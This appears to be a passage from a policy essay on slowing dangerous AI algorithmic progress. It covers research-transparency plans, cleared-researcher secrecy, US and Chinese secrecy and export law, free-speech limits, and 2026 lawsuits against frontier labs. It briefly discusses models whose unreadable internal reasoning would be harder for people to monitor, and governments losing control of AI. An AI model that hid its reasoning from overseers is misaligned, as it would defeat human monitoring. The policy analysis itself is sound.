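The planners argue that total transparency would discourage racing by reducing the reward for discovery. A company searches for better algorithms partly because its rivals won't have them. If it has to publish at once, it pays for the search and its rivals share the benefit. The planners give the example of models that reason in strings of internal numbers instead of readable text, which might be more capable but would be harder for people to monitor. A company might develop one today for fear that a competitor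 will do so first. Under total transparency, it could see whether anyone was trying, and it would gain little by going first.

Filtered transparency would leave that incentive in place. A company that had invested in unreadable reasoning would also have a reason to persuade auditors that such reasoning was safe.

But people also look for algorithms for reasons other than commercial advantage. A critic of the plan points out that most past advances in AI, including the transformer, came from researchers who gave their ideas away. Openness may reduce the reward for each discovery while giving every researcher more ideas to build on, so its net effect on the pace of research is uncertain. Openness might also discourage companies from running tests that could embarrass them, because they couldn't hide the results. The planners acknowledge that risk, and they expect leading companies and much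 of the US government to oppose the plan.

### Slowing discovery instead of containing it

Under total transparency, any covert project can read about a dangerous method once it exists, so Plan A relies mainly on having fewer discoveries to leak. A consortium of countries makes sure that most improvement comes from larger training runs. It steers the remaining algorithmic work towards advances that are hard to copy, such as huge collections of practice tasks, software designed for particular chips, and methods that help only at large scale. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* adds that American and Chinese regulators would jointly ban "egregiously dangerous research directions" and that the evidence behind each ban would be public.

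A simple calculation shows why the pace of discovery can matter more than secrecy. Suppose that a covert project makes no discoveries of its own and that the leak estimates apply to progress measured in orders of magnitude. After three years, leaked methods would have made it this many times more efficient:

| Regime | If legal research improves efficiency 10-fold a year | If it improves efficiency 3-fold a year |
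|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 102 | 9.1 |
| Filtered transparency | 26 | 4.7 |
| Algorithmic security | 2.6 | 1.6 |

Complete openness with slow research would help the covert project less than filtered transparency with fast research. Algorithmic security would help it even less, even with fast research, if it worked as well as the planners estimate. The calculation also assumes steady progress. A single breakthrough that fits on a page would probably leak in full under complete openness or filtered transparency, however much leaks on average.

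Algorithmic progress is harder to limit than compute because regulators can count chips but can't issue permits for ideas that nobody has had yet. Several of Plan A's other limits are meant to work through cap-and-trade, in which companies buy and sell permits under a fixed total, but *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* says that limits on algorithmic progress are more difficult to set up that way.

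The plan is also vague about how governments would settle disagreements. *Total research transparency would be nice*, a supportive forum post, says that rules would be decided mainly through openness. Countries would see one another's research and discuss anything that worried them. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique, welcomes public knowledge of how AI works but objects that the plan contains no actual decision procedures.

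That gap matters most for a sudden breakthrough, because debate about a ban would start only after everyone had the method. One remedy on Scher's list of mechanisms is to have researchers register sensitive experiments in advance, so that regulators can review them before they begin. But covert projects could use a public register to see which directions looked promising, and keeping it secret would reduce the openness that the plan depends on.

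### Sharing among cleared researchers

One critic of *AI 2040* would restrict advanced AI knowledge to people with a security clearance, who would each sign a document accepting that sharing it was a serious crime. The United States and China would each station officials and researchers permanently in the other's laboratories. The critic would prefer to close the laboratories altogether, but sees these measures as a useful step until closure becomes politically possible.

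The critic cites American secrecy rules on military radar and nuclear weapons as evidence that governments can restrict technical knowledge for decades. Those rules were meant to keep knowledge from foreign powers, whereas the AI rules would share it with China and keep it from almost everyone else. The main benefit of the AI rules would be slower research.

This responds directly to the cheap, easily copied discovery that Byrnes fears. A reader who sided with *AI 2040* objected, as Byrnes's critics did, that most algorithmic progress (about 90 per cent, by the reader's estimate) depends on scale.

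Another commenter asked what would happen if the cleared researchers found an extremely efficient way to train superintelligence. Both governments would know the method and could run it secretly on a modest number of chips, and neither could tell whether the other had done so. The commenter thought the arrangement might still make sense in two cases. Each government might be so afraid of losing control of the AI that it would hold back even if it thought the other was cheating, but that takes much more conviction than signing a treaty with inspections. Or the secrecy might only be meant to gain time before anyone finds such a method.

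The critic chose the second answer. It would be better for only two governments to have the method than for everyone to, but the critic still put the chance of human extinction within three years at 95 per cent. The benefit of secrecy was that it delayed the discovery and gave people longer to find another solution.

The danger grows over time even if both governments are usually cautious. If each independently has a 10 per cent chance a year of secretly using the method, the chance that at least one does so is 19 per cent in the first year and 65 per cent within five years. Under total research transparency, those two governments and many other groups would have the method from the start. Neither policy offers much protection after such a discovery, so the choice between them depends on which is more likely to delay the discovery and which leads to better decisions in the meantime.

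One of the *AI 2040* planners replied that restrictions on speech would make it harder for the public to judge AI's risks, but was open to stricter rules if they gained political support and someone found a way to limit the harm. The critic thought that better public information would change few minds, and that people who still dismiss the danger have already had enough evidence.

### What secrecy and export law cover

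No American law was written to control general AI training methods. Existing laws apply only at certain points, such as when an inventor files for a patent or a company sends technology abroad.

| Rule | Unpublished idea | Paper | Product | How a breach might come to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Invention Secrecy Act | Only if the inventor has applied for a patent | Yes, after a secrecy order | If it reveals the invention | Officials notice the disclosure or a foreign patent filing |
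| US classification | If the government owns or controls it | On the same condition | On the same condition | Review before publication, monitoring of cleared staff, leak inquiries |
| US export controls | If the technology is on the control list and goes to a foreigner | No | If it is on the control list | Shipping records, company audits, tip-offs |
| China's draft export controls | If the technology is on the list and leaves the country | Exempt once public | Includes listed models deployed abroad, but not online access to them | Registration and licence records, tip-offs |

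The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets defence agencies ask the patent office to keep an invention secret if publishing it might harm national security. A secrecy order lasts up to a year, and officials can renew it. An inventor who knowingly ignores the order risks up to two years in prison, and one who obeys can claim compensation. About 6,000 orders have been in force in recent years.

The Invention Secrecy Act can cover private inventions that received no government money. In 1978 the computer scientist George Davida received a secrecy order for a device that encrypted data, though officials withdrew the order within months after his university protested. But a developer can avoid the patent office's attention by not applying for a patent. Google first applied for a patent on the transformer in May 2017 and published its paper on the design the next month, so officials would have had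 only weeks to recognise the transformer's importance before publication.

Under a 2009 executive order, officials may classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, or that someone produces for it. They could therefore classify a government laboratory's breakthrough, or a contractor's if the contract covered it, but normally not a company's independent discovery. The main exception is information about the design of nuclear weapons, which the Atomic Energy Act treats as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even someone who has never worked for the government. Congress could pass a similar law for AI algorithms, but it would have to define which algorithms the law covered without knowing what future ones would look like.

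American export controls can apply to know-how as well as goods. If a technology is on the control list, explaining it to a foreign colleague in California can count as exporting it to that colleague's country. But the rules exempt published information and manuscripts submitted for publication. They also exempt research whose results scientists normally share, if the researchers haven't accepted secrecy restrictions. A company might therefore need a licence to email an unclassified method to an engineer in Beijing, but not to post it publicly.

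A January 2025 rule came closest to covering frontier AI directly. It controlled exports of the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but not the methods behind them. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule.

China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October 2026. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), they include technologies for models, agents and computing clusters. The draft exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers, and simplifies licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said that one aim was to prevent misuse and that most AI technology would stay freely exportable. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that, until a final list takes effect, companies must register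 exports of the listed technologies in advance.

An exemption for technology that is already public doesn't settle whether a company may be the first to publish a listed method. That question will matter for Chinese companies that release open-weight models and describe how they built them. In both countries, export controls mainly protect a national advantage and don't stop a domestic company from using a dangerous method.

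### Free speech and trade secrets

An American law against publishing algorithms would also have to survive a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. Courts are especially suspicious of orders that stop people from publishing. In 1971 the Supreme Court let newspapers print the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not justified blocking publication.

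The best precedent for a ban is a 1979 case in which a federal judge, relying partly on the Atomic Energy Act, stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The order held for about six months. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information, so no higher court decided whether the judge was right. A judge might treat instructions for building dangerous AI in the same way, but the government would have to show a comparable danger and would have no equivalent law to rely on.

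Restrictions on publishing computer code may also conflict with the First Amendment. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required a licence to publish his encryption program. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held that the rules violated his right to free speech. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules first, so the ruling never became binding precedent. Another appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code.

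A limit on training runs would be easier to defend than a limit on publication, because training a model is an activity with physical effects, while a paper only describes that activity. Restrictions on people who have agreed to secrecy are also easier to defend. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced a former CIA officer's promise to submit his writing for review. Similar agreements could be part of the proposal to share AI knowledge among cleared researchers, but they would not bind an outsider who found the same method independently.

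Requiring publication could be expensive for the government, because the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property and that the government may owe compensation for disclosing them. The case concerned data that a pesticide maker had given to regulators, and the company's claim was strongest for data submitted under a legal promise of confidentiality. The government might therefore have to compensate AI companies for publishing methods they developed before total research transparency became law. It would have a stronger legal position if it warned companies first and made publication a condition of permission for future research.

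### Lawsuits to stop or protect development

Without new legislation, campaigners have asked the courts to act. Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other nonprofits filed *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) in San Francisco on 12 November. The complaint accuses Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business of breaking California's law against unlawful business practices. It relies heavily on the companies' own warnings, such as Anthropic's statement to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident.

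Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the complaint calls five practices unlawful, including recursive self-improvement and the development of superintelligence. The nonprofits say they have had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). No court had ruled by 13 November.

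EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) describes the court order the nonprofits want. The order would bar the companies from developing or deploying AI systems more capable than their best ones on the date of the complaint, and from letting AI systems autonomously conduct or direct research into more capable systems.

The second restriction would apply to a search before it produced a model or even an idea, earlier than secrecy or export law usually applies. But "autonomously" could be hard to interpret at a company like OpenAI, where people set the priorities and agents do much of the work. A judge would have to decide how much human direction keeps a search from counting as autonomous.

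The order would still allow people at the five companies to discover a hundredfold efficiency gain and publish it, provided they used it only to train cheaper models of the same ability. Everyone else could then use the method without restriction, because an injunction binds only the defendants. The court would also need a way to compare the abilities of unreleased models. Company records, staff testimony and outside tests could provide evidence of a breach. A company that disobeyed could face penalties for contempt of court, whereas the voluntary White House Accord has no such penalties.

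Florida has a narrower request pending. Bot Mutiny reports that in September the state asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Such an order could allow a search to continue if the overseer approved it.

Companies that slow down together can also be sued. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, describes a case that four paying users of AI services filed in September. They argue that the companies broke competition law by agreeing to slow development, which would make subscriptions less valuable. Part of their evidence is that the heads of three rival companies publicly supported Amodei's call for a slowdown on the day he published it. The users don't object to a company slowing down on its own, and Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026)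 notes that they don't object to companies asking the government for regulation either.

The same theory could be used against an agreement among developers to withhold a dangerous method, since rivals would be jointly deciding what to keep off the market. Amodei foresaw this problem and wrote that it would help if the US government mediated such talks between developers or "at least" enabled them. It would be safer for Congress to authorise these talks before any two companies find the same breakthrough, because applying for permission afterwards would reveal that they had found something.
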